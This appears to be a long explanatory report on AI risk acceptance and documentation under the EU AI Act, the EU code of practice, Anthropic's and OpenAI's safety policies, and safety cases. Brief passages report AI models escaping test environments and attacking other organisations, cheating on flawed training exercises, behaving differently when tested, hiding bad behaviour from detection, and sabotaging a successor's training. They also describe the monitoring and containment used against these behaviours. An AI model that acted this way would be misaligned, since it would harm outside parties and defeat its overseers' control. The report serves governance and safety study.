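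Over five years the flaw would kill five patients. British regulators value the prevention of a death at roughly £2 million, so the repair is worth £10 million:

cost ÷ benefit = £18 million ÷ (5 × £2 million) = 1.8

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the repair because it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the company can skip the repair only if the ratio of cost to benefit is grossly above 1. No law defines "grossly", but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the regulator suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2, the company would have to spend up to £20 million, so it must repair the flaw. If the repair cost £200 million, the ratio would be 20 and the company could release the software as it is.

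The formula for the best level of effort shows how much more safety this buys. If d is the disproportion factor, the firm should keep adding effort until

m = (1/k)·ln(dkH/c)

and the residual harm is c/(dk). With k at 0.5 and c at €1 million, as before, a factor of 3 adds 2.2 units of effort and cuts the residual harm from €2 million to about €0.67 million. The firm spends €2.2 million to prevent €1.33 million of harm. That looks wasteful, but the people exposed to the risk often don't share in the profits, and the firm may have underestimated the harm.

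But ALARP needs a fairly good estimate of the risk. If the number of deaths could be wrong by a factor of 12 in either direction, like the five-part estimate of cyber damage, the ratio for the hospital software could be from 0.15 to about 22, and the company could justify either decision. Estimates for frontier models are often at least this uncertain, so a developer's claim of gross disproportion would be hard to refute.

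### As far as technically feasible

Article 9(5) of the AI Act (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must also be "judged to be acceptable".

Neither test mentions cost. Read literally, the Act would require the company to repair its software whether the repair cost £18 million or £200 million, since retraining is technically possible either way. The company could leave the flaw only if a repair were impossible, for instance because too few scans of the rare bleeding existed anywhere. It would then need other controls where appropriate, such as having a doctor check every patient with matching symptoms, and would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

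This strictness could cause deaths. If retraining took a year and the company had to wait for it, 40 patients would die to save one. The company could argue that retraining isn't feasible yet and that the doctor's check is enough until it is, but it is unclear from Article 9 whether that argument would succeed.

Teichmann argues that the Act adopts the British rule. He compares its risk classes to the ALARP bands, treating banned uses as intolerable, high-risk uses as belonging in the middle band, and the rest as broadly acceptable. On this reading, providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until going further would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits". He relies on the word "acceptable" in Article 9(5) and on Article 9(4), under which risk measures should achieve "an appropriate balance". He also treats "as far as possible" in Article 15(4) as synonymous with ALARP.

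The comparison of bands is helpful, but the wording of Article 9 only weakly supports the rest. The article contains no test of gross disproportion. "Technically feasible" is close to "physically possible", which Asquith distinguished from "reasonably practicable". The balance in Article 9(4) concerns how the Act's requirements interact, for example when a change that reduces bias also makes a system less accurate. It doesn't obviously cover weighing safety against money. The European Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for the paragraph on residual risk, but the final law has none.

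Some evidence supports Teichmann. Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and some legal scholars think the new wording leaves room for weighing costs. ALARP is therefore a possible reading of "acceptable", but a provider that skips a feasible repair because of its price takes a legal risk.

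Teichmann's paragraph numbers for Article 9 match the final Act, but he cites the transparency duties as Article 52, their number in the draft. They are now in Article 50.

### Benefits that outweigh the risks

*Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analyses the 2021 draft, where the rule on residual risk was in Article 9(4). Schuett concludes that a risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. But providers can't simply apply their own appetite for risk, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett also infers from the logic of the process that a provider has to stop if no measure can make the risk acceptable, though Article 9 doesn't state this.

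Weighing benefits against risks would let the company release its software at once, because it saves 40 lives for each death it causes. But the software would also pass this test if the repair cost only £100, or if it had a dozen more flaws of the same size that anyone could fix in an afternoon. A very useful product could therefore pass while being much more dangerous than necessary. Schuett's reading avoids this problem, because he thinks a provider can judge a risk acceptable only after taking all the required measures, including reducing risk through design, and should weigh benefits only against the risk that remains.

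A stricter version compares the benefit of each repair with its cost, as in the ordinary cost-benefit test. The price of the repair affects the result under some rules and not others:

| Rule | Repair costs £5 million | Repair costs £18 million | Repair costs £200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | May skip it | May skip it | May skip it |
| ALARP with a factor of 2 | Must repair | Must repair | May skip it |
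| As far as technically feasible | Must repair | Must repair | Must repair |
| Benefits of the software outweigh its risks | May skip it | May skip it | May skip it |
| Benefit of the repair exceeds its cost | Must repair | May skip it | May skip it |

For a system like this one, with measurable risks, ALARP with a fixed upper limit seems the best of these. It considers the cost of a repair without treating a patient's life as just another expense. But none of the calculations shows who dies. If the bleeding mostly affected pregnant women, a total of 39 lives saved would leave out a serious question of discrimination. Schuett points out that weighing risks and benefits involves difficult value judgements, and that the draft gave providers no guidance on them.

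### Criteria and safety margins in the European Code

Article 9 applies to high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice requires developers who sign the code to describe in advance, in their safety frameworks, the criteria they will use to decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and to justify those criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises this as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds" and explain how they guide decisions.

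The Code doesn't say how high the thresholds should be, so Commitment 4 works like a fixed limit that each developer chooses for itself. A developer can't exceed its limit just because a repair is expensive. But it can avoid the repair by choosing a high limit at the start, if it can justify that choice to the AI Office.

The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty. The sources of risk may change, for instance if people find ways to make a model more capable after its release. The assessment may be wrong, for instance if testers missed some of what the model could do. The safeguards may work less well than expected because somebody gets around them or switches them off.

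The earlier example of 20 criminal groups shows what such a margin might look like. The developer estimated €5 million of damage a year, assuming that 5% of the groups got past the safeguards and 10% of those succeeded. Suppose it allows for a doubling of the success rate through later improvements, a further factor of 1.5 for weak testing, and a doubling of the share that gets past the safeguards. If everything goes wrong together, the damage is

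€5 million × 2 × 1.5 × 2 = €30 million a year

If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be this bad at once. Combining them the same way as the errors in the five-part estimate gives a factor of about 2.9, or €14.5 million a year. If the limit were €20 million, the model would pass with this margin but fail with the sixfold one. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because a new technique for getting more out of a model may also reveal what the testers missed. A cautious developer would therefore use a margin closer to sixfold.

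The developer takes the safety margin into account when deciding whether it may proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, it may not develop, use or release the model. It must also act if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. Acting early gives it time to add safeguards before it has to withdraw a model that customers depend on.

### The argument from marginal risk

These rules are based on the risk a project creates. A developer can instead look at marginal risk, the risk its project adds to what would exist anyway. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this approach sensible in general, and marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk. European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. However, Williams and colleagues worry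 about developers using a competitor's dangerous model as the baseline. In October 2025, they found signs of this in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The argument for relaxing safeguards on this basis goes roughly as follows:

1. A competitor has released a model with the same dangerous abilities as ours.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
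3. Anyone whom our safeguards stop can do the same harm with the competitor's model, so our safeguards prevent very little.
4. Safeguards that prevent very little aren't worth their cost.
5. We may therefore relax ours.

It is hard to establish that two models have the same abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and test results that aren't comparable with its own. Williams and colleagues note that these sources may exaggerate what the model can do.

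A small mistake here can matter a lot. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model lets all 20 criminal groups attack with a 10% chance of success, causing €100 million of damage a year. If our model without safeguards would raise their chance to 12%, removing the safeguards adds €20 million a year. That is four times the damage our model would have caused with safeguards if the competitor's model didn't exist.

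Comparing safeguards is no easier, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders can't see them all by using the model. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

Our safeguards plausibly prevent very little of some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can download an equally capable model without filters, filters on ours won't stop him. But criminals may also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither model could do alone. The claim that our safeguards prevent very little is much less plausible for accidents. If a chatbot without certain safeguards harms one user in a million, and two companies with 100 million users each remove them, 200 people are harmed, compared with 100 if only one company does.

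Even when all the premises hold, the choice of baseline can hide a large increase in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose criminals succeed 4% of the time without AI, and each new model raises that rate by 2 percentage points. After ten models they succeed 24% of the time, an increase of 20 points. Yet each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 2 points by comparing its model with what was already available.

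OpenAI's framework limits this erosion a little. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the competitor and acknowledge the change publicly. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code allows comparisons with openly available models when a developer decides how well to protect its own model from theft, but they couldn't tell whether it allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

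### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer makes this commitment independent of what competitors do, a change the company made in February 2026.

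Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives a somewhat different and more practical account in *responsible scaling policy v3*, where he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might need protection against state-backed thieves within two years, and he saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that could last for years. He also expects a long period in which nobody can show whether the risk is low or high. If Anthropic paused alone during that period, he thinks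 most people would see it as a false alarm.

The earlier promise was also weaker than it looked. GovAI points to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI also notes that Anthropic's starting point has changed from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others did less, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

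The new policy attaches conditions to any use of the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its next risk report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

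Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
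| All competitors with highly capable models can argue strongly that they are safe | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weaker safety measures | Nothing specific |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the last situation the most likely and notes that Anthropic's list leaves it out. The company does say it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the list doesn't cover.

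The more basic criticism is that every developer can reason this way. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes ten hypothetical companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, so the total rises by 10%. A company can also make any increase look small by splitting it into smaller steps.

A commenter replied with an example meant to show that one more developer can add very little risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points.

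But each of the three developers can count itself as the third, in which case their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points and nobody takes responsibility for the other 80. The discount also depends on how dangerous the competitors are. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building such an AI, the third would add 0.88 points, almost as much as the 0.9 it would add alone. The marginal-risk argument therefore gives a developer the largest discount when the world is in the greatest danger.

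This doesn't prove that Anthropic should pause alone. If the other two developers would continue regardless, a pause would remove only 2.9 points, and Anthropic might do more good by staying in the race and working on safety. GovAI considers it better to admit this than to keep a promise that the company wouldn't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and argues that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

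Anthropic has at least promised to analyse in its risk reports the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if the company's marginal contribution is small. In the commenter's example, the public would learn of an 89% risk from three such reports, but only of an increase of 2.9 percentage points from each of three reports on marginal risk.

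## How mitigations are recorded against each risk

A decision to accept a risk depends on facts that can change, such as how many mistakes a filter catches or which databases a system can reach. If nobody records those facts next to the risk, the company can't tell later whether the decision still makes sense. For a small project, a risk register is usually enough. Developers of high-risk systems and frontier models also write longer documents that connect the safeguards to a legal duty or to the decision to train or release a model.

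### The risk register

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer questions about orders. The assistant can look up customer accounts, so it might disclose personal data to the wrong person. The shop's entry for this risk could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone tricks the assistant into revealing the addresses and orders of thousands of customers |
| Inherent level | A 20% chance each year of €5 million in harm |
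| Evidence | One such leak in five years of running a similar assistant without safeguards |
| Mitigations | A filter that blocks answers containing other people's data, and a second program that reviews the answers the filter lets through |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Test of effectiveness | 1,000 staged leaks: the filter stopped 900, and the review stopped 50 of the other 100 |
| Residual level | A 1% chance each year of €5 million in harm |
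| Accepted by | Chief operating officer, on 3 March, before launch |
| Review trigger | A new model, access to new data, a real leak, or 12 months |

The scenario has to be specific enough to test. If the entry is just "privacy", the staff who stage the leaks won't know what to simulate.

The evidence field shows how much to trust the inherent level, which here is not much. One leak in five years gives an estimate of 20% a year, but the true figure could plausibly be from under 1% to about 70%. The filter's results are far more reliable because they come from 1,000 trials.

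The owner keeps the safeguards working, while someone else decides whether the shop can accept the remaining risk. A head of customer service who has promised to cut waiting times is probably not the best judge of whether the assistant is safe to launch. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes a similar separation for large developers. At least one executive supports and monitors how systemic risk is managed, and that person must not also be in charge of research or product development.

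The residual level comes from multiplying three numbers:

residual probability = 20% × share the filter misses × share of those misses that the review also misses

The filter misses 10%, which leaves 2%. The review then misses half of what reaches it, which leaves 1%. Expected harm falls from €1 million a year to €50,000.

The last of the three numbers is easy to get wrong. Suppose the shop had tested the review separately, on all 1,000 staged leaks, and it had stopped 500. If the two programs fail independently, the shop can expect the review to stop half of the 100 leaks that got past the filter. But both programs might look for the usual format of an address and miss one that the assistant spells out in words. In the worst case, all 500 leaks that the review stopped are among the 900 that the filter stopped. The review then misses whatever the filter misses, so the residual probability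 is 2% and the expected harm is €100,000 a year.

The review could also catch every leak that the filter misses, in which case nothing gets through. Testing the two programs separately therefore shows only that the residual probability is between 0% and 2%. If the shop accepts only risks below 1.5%, the decision to launch depends on an assumption that readers can't see unless the entry states it.

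The shop can avoid the assumption by testing the review on the filter's 100 misses, as in the table. If the review had stopped only 20 of them, the residual probability would have been 1.6%. The result also shows whether the review is worth paying for. The review prevents €50,000 of expected harm a year if the two programs fail independently, but none if it misses everything the filter misses.

A register also helps when somebody wants to remove a safeguard. Suppose an engineer switches off the filter because it slows the assistant down. The review still stops half of all leaks, so the yearly probability rises to 10% and the expected harm to €500,000. The filter may also stop the assistant from revealing staff passwords, a different risk with a different owner. If each row names its safeguards, the engineer can search for the filter and find everyone who relies on it.

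A risk register contains only the risks that somebody thought of, and it treats each one separately. A reader can learn from it that a team dealt with twelve risks, but not whether the team missed a thirteenth or whether the twelve together are too many.

### What the larger documents connect

The longer documents differ mainly in what they connect the safeguards to:

| Document | What it connects | Main readers | Timing |
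|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | One system's design, tests and risk management with the Act's requirements | Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies | Before the system goes on the market, with later updates |
| Model Report under the EU Code | A model's risks and safeguards with the decision to proceed | The AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, with later updates |
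| Anthropic's Risk Report | The remaining risks of the company's models with their benefits | The public and Anthropic's staff | Every three to six months |
| Safety case under OpenAI's guidelines | Evidence about a training run with the decision to start or continue it | OpenAI's senior leaders | Before the run starts or continues |

### Technical documentation under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The shop's assistant probably wouldn't need any, because answering questions about orders isn't a listed use. Software that ranks job applicants would need it once the postponed rules apply.

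The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider starts with a general description of the system, including its purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The provider then describes the design choices, data, tests and human oversight arrangements. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers drafting manuals*, a law firm's guide, adds that the provider must cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, how it identifies and mitigates risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and any changes it makes during the system's life.

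Suppose a provider finds that its ranking software gives lower scores to applicants who took time off to raise children. It retrains the software on corrected data, and the gap disappears. The documentation should describe the fault, the retraining and the test that showed the retraining had worked. It should also give the version number of the software tested, because the result applies only to that version. If the provider retrains the software again a year later to make it faster, the gap could return, and the old test result would no longer be evidence about the product on sale.

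Annex IV also requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. This makes it harder to add a favorable test after the fact, and inspectors know whom to question.

The Annex doesn't require a risk register, however. A provider can describe its risk management in one chapter and its tests in another, and leave the reader to work out which test belongs to which risk. A register that refers to each test report by number solves this problem with little extra work, since the provider needs most of the information anyway.

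Under Article 11 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, providers of AI systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, draw up a single set of documents that covers both the Act and the product's own safety law. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology changes.

Companies still have little authoritative guidance on how much to write. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives practical recommendations until European standards are ready. It isn't binding, and AESIA expects to keep revising it as those standards and the Commission's guidelines appear.

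### The Model Report

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before they release a model. The report contains much of what a risk register does. For each systemic risk, the developer gives its estimate and the comparison with the fully elicited model. The report also describes every safeguard.

Measure 7.2 requires more than a register, which may record the decision to proceed only as a name and a date. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

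The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the earlier example of 20 criminal groups, 5% got past the safeguards, 10% of those succeeded, and each success did €50 million of damage, for a total of €5 million a year. If the developer's limit were €20 million, its justification would fail once 20% of the groups got past the safeguards:

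20 × 0.20 × 0.10 × €50 million = €20 million a year

A developer that writes this figure down before release knows what its monitoring staff should measure. It also can't easily decide later, if 25% are getting through, that the limit was meant to be looser.

Measure 7.3 requires the description of each safeguard to include its limitations. One example in the Code is that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to identify in the future. The model might, for instance, stop behaving badly in ways the developer can recognise but continue in others. A developer that reported only the fall in detected cases would make the safeguard look better than it is.

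The developer must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, plus at least five random samples of what went into and came out of the model in each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't choose flattering ones. They are also a check on the tests themselves. Suppose a software fault crashed 10% of the runs, and the testers counted each crash as a failure by the model. The chance that at least one of five random samples comes from a crashed run is

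1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Five samples would therefore miss the fault more often than not. With 30 samples the chance of including a crashed run is about 96%, and the AI Office can ask for more samples if it has doubts.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. A condition listed in the report may have come true, or the model may have gained new tools or more computing power for each answer. Other reasons can include an incident involving a similar model from another company, or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

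For its most capable models, the developer also sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is less than a month away. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, so the AI Office can see whether a developer raised its estimate of a risk before or after an incident.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Model Report usually covers one model, although a developer can cover several in one report if they make sense only together. Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers all its publicly available models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. Covering models together suits risks that depend on the whole company, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor.

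For each way its models could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic reports the evidence about their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and how well they work. It then assesses the remaining absolute risk, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its description of the safeguards or to track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. If it reported in March that two people must approve access to a model's parameters, then dropped that rule in May, its next report should disclose the change and discuss how it affected the risk. Anthropic also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

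Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release, so it can release a model or start using one internally between reports. If it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis at that time. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews decisions about internal use that would otherwise have gone unreviewed and considers whether they still look reasonable given new information.

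The review is useful because a company can learn from a decision that turned out badly. But for internal models, outsiders may get the reasons only after staff have used the model for weeks. Some of the most serious risks in Anthropic's policy concern internal use, so this delay is a weakness of the schedule.

### Safety cases

A risk register starts with individual risks and lists what the company does about each, whereas a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the developer has to defend that conclusion for a specific context of use.

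The shop's conclusion might be that its assistant is safe enough to answer questions about orders. To support this, the shop could argue that it has found all the important ways the assistant can cause harm, that the safeguards reduce each harm to an acceptable level, and that staff would notice if a safeguard stopped working. Each claim needs evidence or further claims to support it. The 1,000 staged leaks support the claim about safeguards, but not the claim that the shop has found every important harm. To support that claim, the shop might show that outside testers spent a month trying to cause trouble and found nothing new.

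This structure shows gaps that can be missed in a register. It also makes clear what the argument covers. The shop's safety case doesn't apply if a clinic uses an identical assistant to answer questions about prescriptions.

A reader can find every claim in a long safety case convincing and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. If the conclusion requires five independent claims, and the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Giving two separate arguments for each of the most important claims helps, as long as the two don't depend on the same evidence.

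*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to assess compliance with future rules. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which it calls early and expects to change, apply the idea to training. The reason to start during training is that the model already acts in test environments, and if it escapes from one, it can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

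According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case for a training run covers three parts of the technology. The first is the training itself. Staff and automated agents look for flawed exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which includes several layers of security around the model and continuing attempts to break them. The third is live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A review trigger in the shop's register, by contrast, works only if somebody remembers to act on it.

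Before senior leaders see the safety case, another staff member writes a dissent report on any flaws in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The reviewers include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, and each can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing all affected runs.

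The dissent report is probably the best idea in the guidelines. People who have worked on a training run for months want it to continue, and they can easily overlook a weak step in their own argument. A written objection also stays in the record with the answer to it, so if the objection turns out to be right, nobody can claim that the problem was impossible to foresee.

A dissent report only works if its writer can disagree safely. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their dismissal from the company, where Wang had co-led the safety case programme. They maintain that they followed the working norms of the time, and they worry that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If those colleagues are afraid, future dissent reports may omit or soften objections.

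### How much to write down

Record-keeping takes staff time away from the safeguards, so the Code applies its proportionality principle to records at each relevant point in a model's life. Developers needn't repeat an assessment that is still appropriate.

Suppose it would cost the shop €2,000 to test the review on the leaks that the filter missed. The test would show whether the expected harm is €50,000 or €100,000 a year, so it is easily worth the money. Now suppose that another risk has an inherent expected harm of only €10,000 a year and the same two safeguards. The test would show only whether the safeguards reduce that harm to €500 or €1,000 a year, so the shop should skip it and record €1,000 in its register.

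Even a trivial risk should have a one-line entry explaining why it is trivial, such as "spam filter, moves messages to a folder, users can recover them". The entry takes a minute to write. Without it, projects wrongly classed as harmless leave no record, so nobody can find them.

The rules also reduce paperwork for small companies, a form of proportionality based on size rather than risk. Under the Code, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may put less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent their size and capacity require. The AI Act already let small firms use simplified technical documentation, and a 2026 amendment, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), extended several such measures. According to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide by the trade association ACT, the relief now covers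 companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that notified bodies must accept the simplified templates.

There is a good argument for this relief. Large companies need detailed records partly because the people who build a system may never meet the people who monitor it. In a firm of ten, everybody can ask the engineer directly. Fixed costs are also a larger burden for a small firm, and ACT had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members.

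But a company's size is a poor measure of the risk it creates. A firm of ten can sell software that ranks a million job applicants, who, unlike the firm's staff, can't ask an engineer how it works. A sensible template for small companies would shorten the general description of the company and its processes but keep the entries on serious risks as detailed as a large provider's.

Large developers can avoid writing nearly identical procedures for different laws by covering several laws in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's rules, and uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. But a regulator then has to check that the shared text meets the definition in its own law.

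Records also have to last long enough to be used. Providers of high-risk systems keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Signatories of the Code keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after its release. They keep information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the record or the incident, whichever is later.

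Developers must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, but the Code sets no retention period for this information. They needn't keep it in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but investigators often most want to know the reasons for a decision, and these may exist only in e-mails and in the memories of people who have since left.

### Paper compliance, redaction and late records

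A company can have complete records that bear little relation to what it does. A filter listed in the risk register may have been off for months, or the person responsible for it may have changed jobs. Demanding more documents can make this paper compliance worse, because staff who have to fill in 200 fields will copy many of them from the last project.

Important information can also stay outside the official records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. An e-mail is easy to ignore because nobody has to answer it. If the warning had been entered in a register, it would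 have needed an owner, and an executive would have had to accept the risk by name. The executives might still have made the same decision, but it would have been harder to make without considering the risk.

The most useful defence against compliance that exists only on paper is a field that somebody can check against the facts. "The filter is effective" can stay in a register for years, whether or not it is true. If the entry is instead "The filter stopped 900 of 1,000 staged leaks on 20 February", somebody can repeat the test, and a much lower result shows that something has changed.

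A complete record of a safeguard's weaknesses would also help attackers, so the Code provides for two versions. The AI Office receives the full Model Report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The developer publishes a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer.

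Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions for similar reasons, and also to protect privacy and comply with the law. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full final version, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Under the policy, a report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Significant redaction can trigger an external review.

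The shop could publish its residual probability, the size of its test and the fact that it tested the review on the filter's misses, while keeping secret the wording that got past both the filter and the review. Readers could then judge the argument, and criminals would learn little. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because the company that benefits from a redaction also decides what counts as a trade secret.

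A record written after a decision can look exactly like one written before it, but its writer already knows what the company chose and can select evidence that supports the choice, perhaps without meaning to. Under the rules, a developer may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and information about any major changes in the risk landscape. The regulator may therefore have the developer's conclusion without the test results behind it for up to three weeks, while customers are already using the model.

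Incidents are another reason to write things down early. The Code warns that information about the events leading up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer notices it. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for storing the records of its agents' interactions during training, evaluation and internal use in a form nobody can alter. An investigator can then compare what the model did with what the safety case predicted.

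The same principle works for a simple register. When the shop learns something new, it should add a dated entry and leave the old one in place, so that a reader can see what the chief operating officer knew on 3 March. A developer that can't publish its register could publish a cryptographic hash of it before release, as Anthropic did for software flaws it couldn't yet reveal. If there is a dispute years later, the developer can hand over the register, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

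## How regulators check that safeguards match the risk

A cryptographic hash can prove that a company hasn't altered its risk register, but someone outside the company with the power to act on the register still has to read it. An outside authority can ask whether a safety protocol exists, whether the company followed it, and whether it was adequate for the risk. A company can have a protocol and follow it even though the protocol is inadequate.

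Suppose the developer in the example of the 20 criminal groups publishes a protocol that lets up to 30% of the groups get past its safeguards. It tests the safeguards every month, and the figure is 28%. As before, 10% of the groups that get through succeed, and each success does €50 million of damage:

20 × 0.28 × 0.10 × €50 million = €28 million a year

The company has kept every promise in its protocol, but an authority that thinks the public should bear at most €20 million a year would call the protocol inadequate.

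Anyone with a web browser can check whether a published protocol exists. To check compliance, an authority needs records or staff who are willing to talk. To judge adequacy, it needs an estimate of the risk, a limit to compare it with, and the confidence to overrule the company's engineers. The main laws go to different lengths:

| Law | Existence | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly once the system is on sale |
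| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, but without routine inspections | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with faster incident reports | No |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, the provider does this alone. It checks its documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration, and adds the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers need a notified body (an independent assessor) unless they have fully applied official European standards. A system inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing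 assessment, which often involves a notified body.

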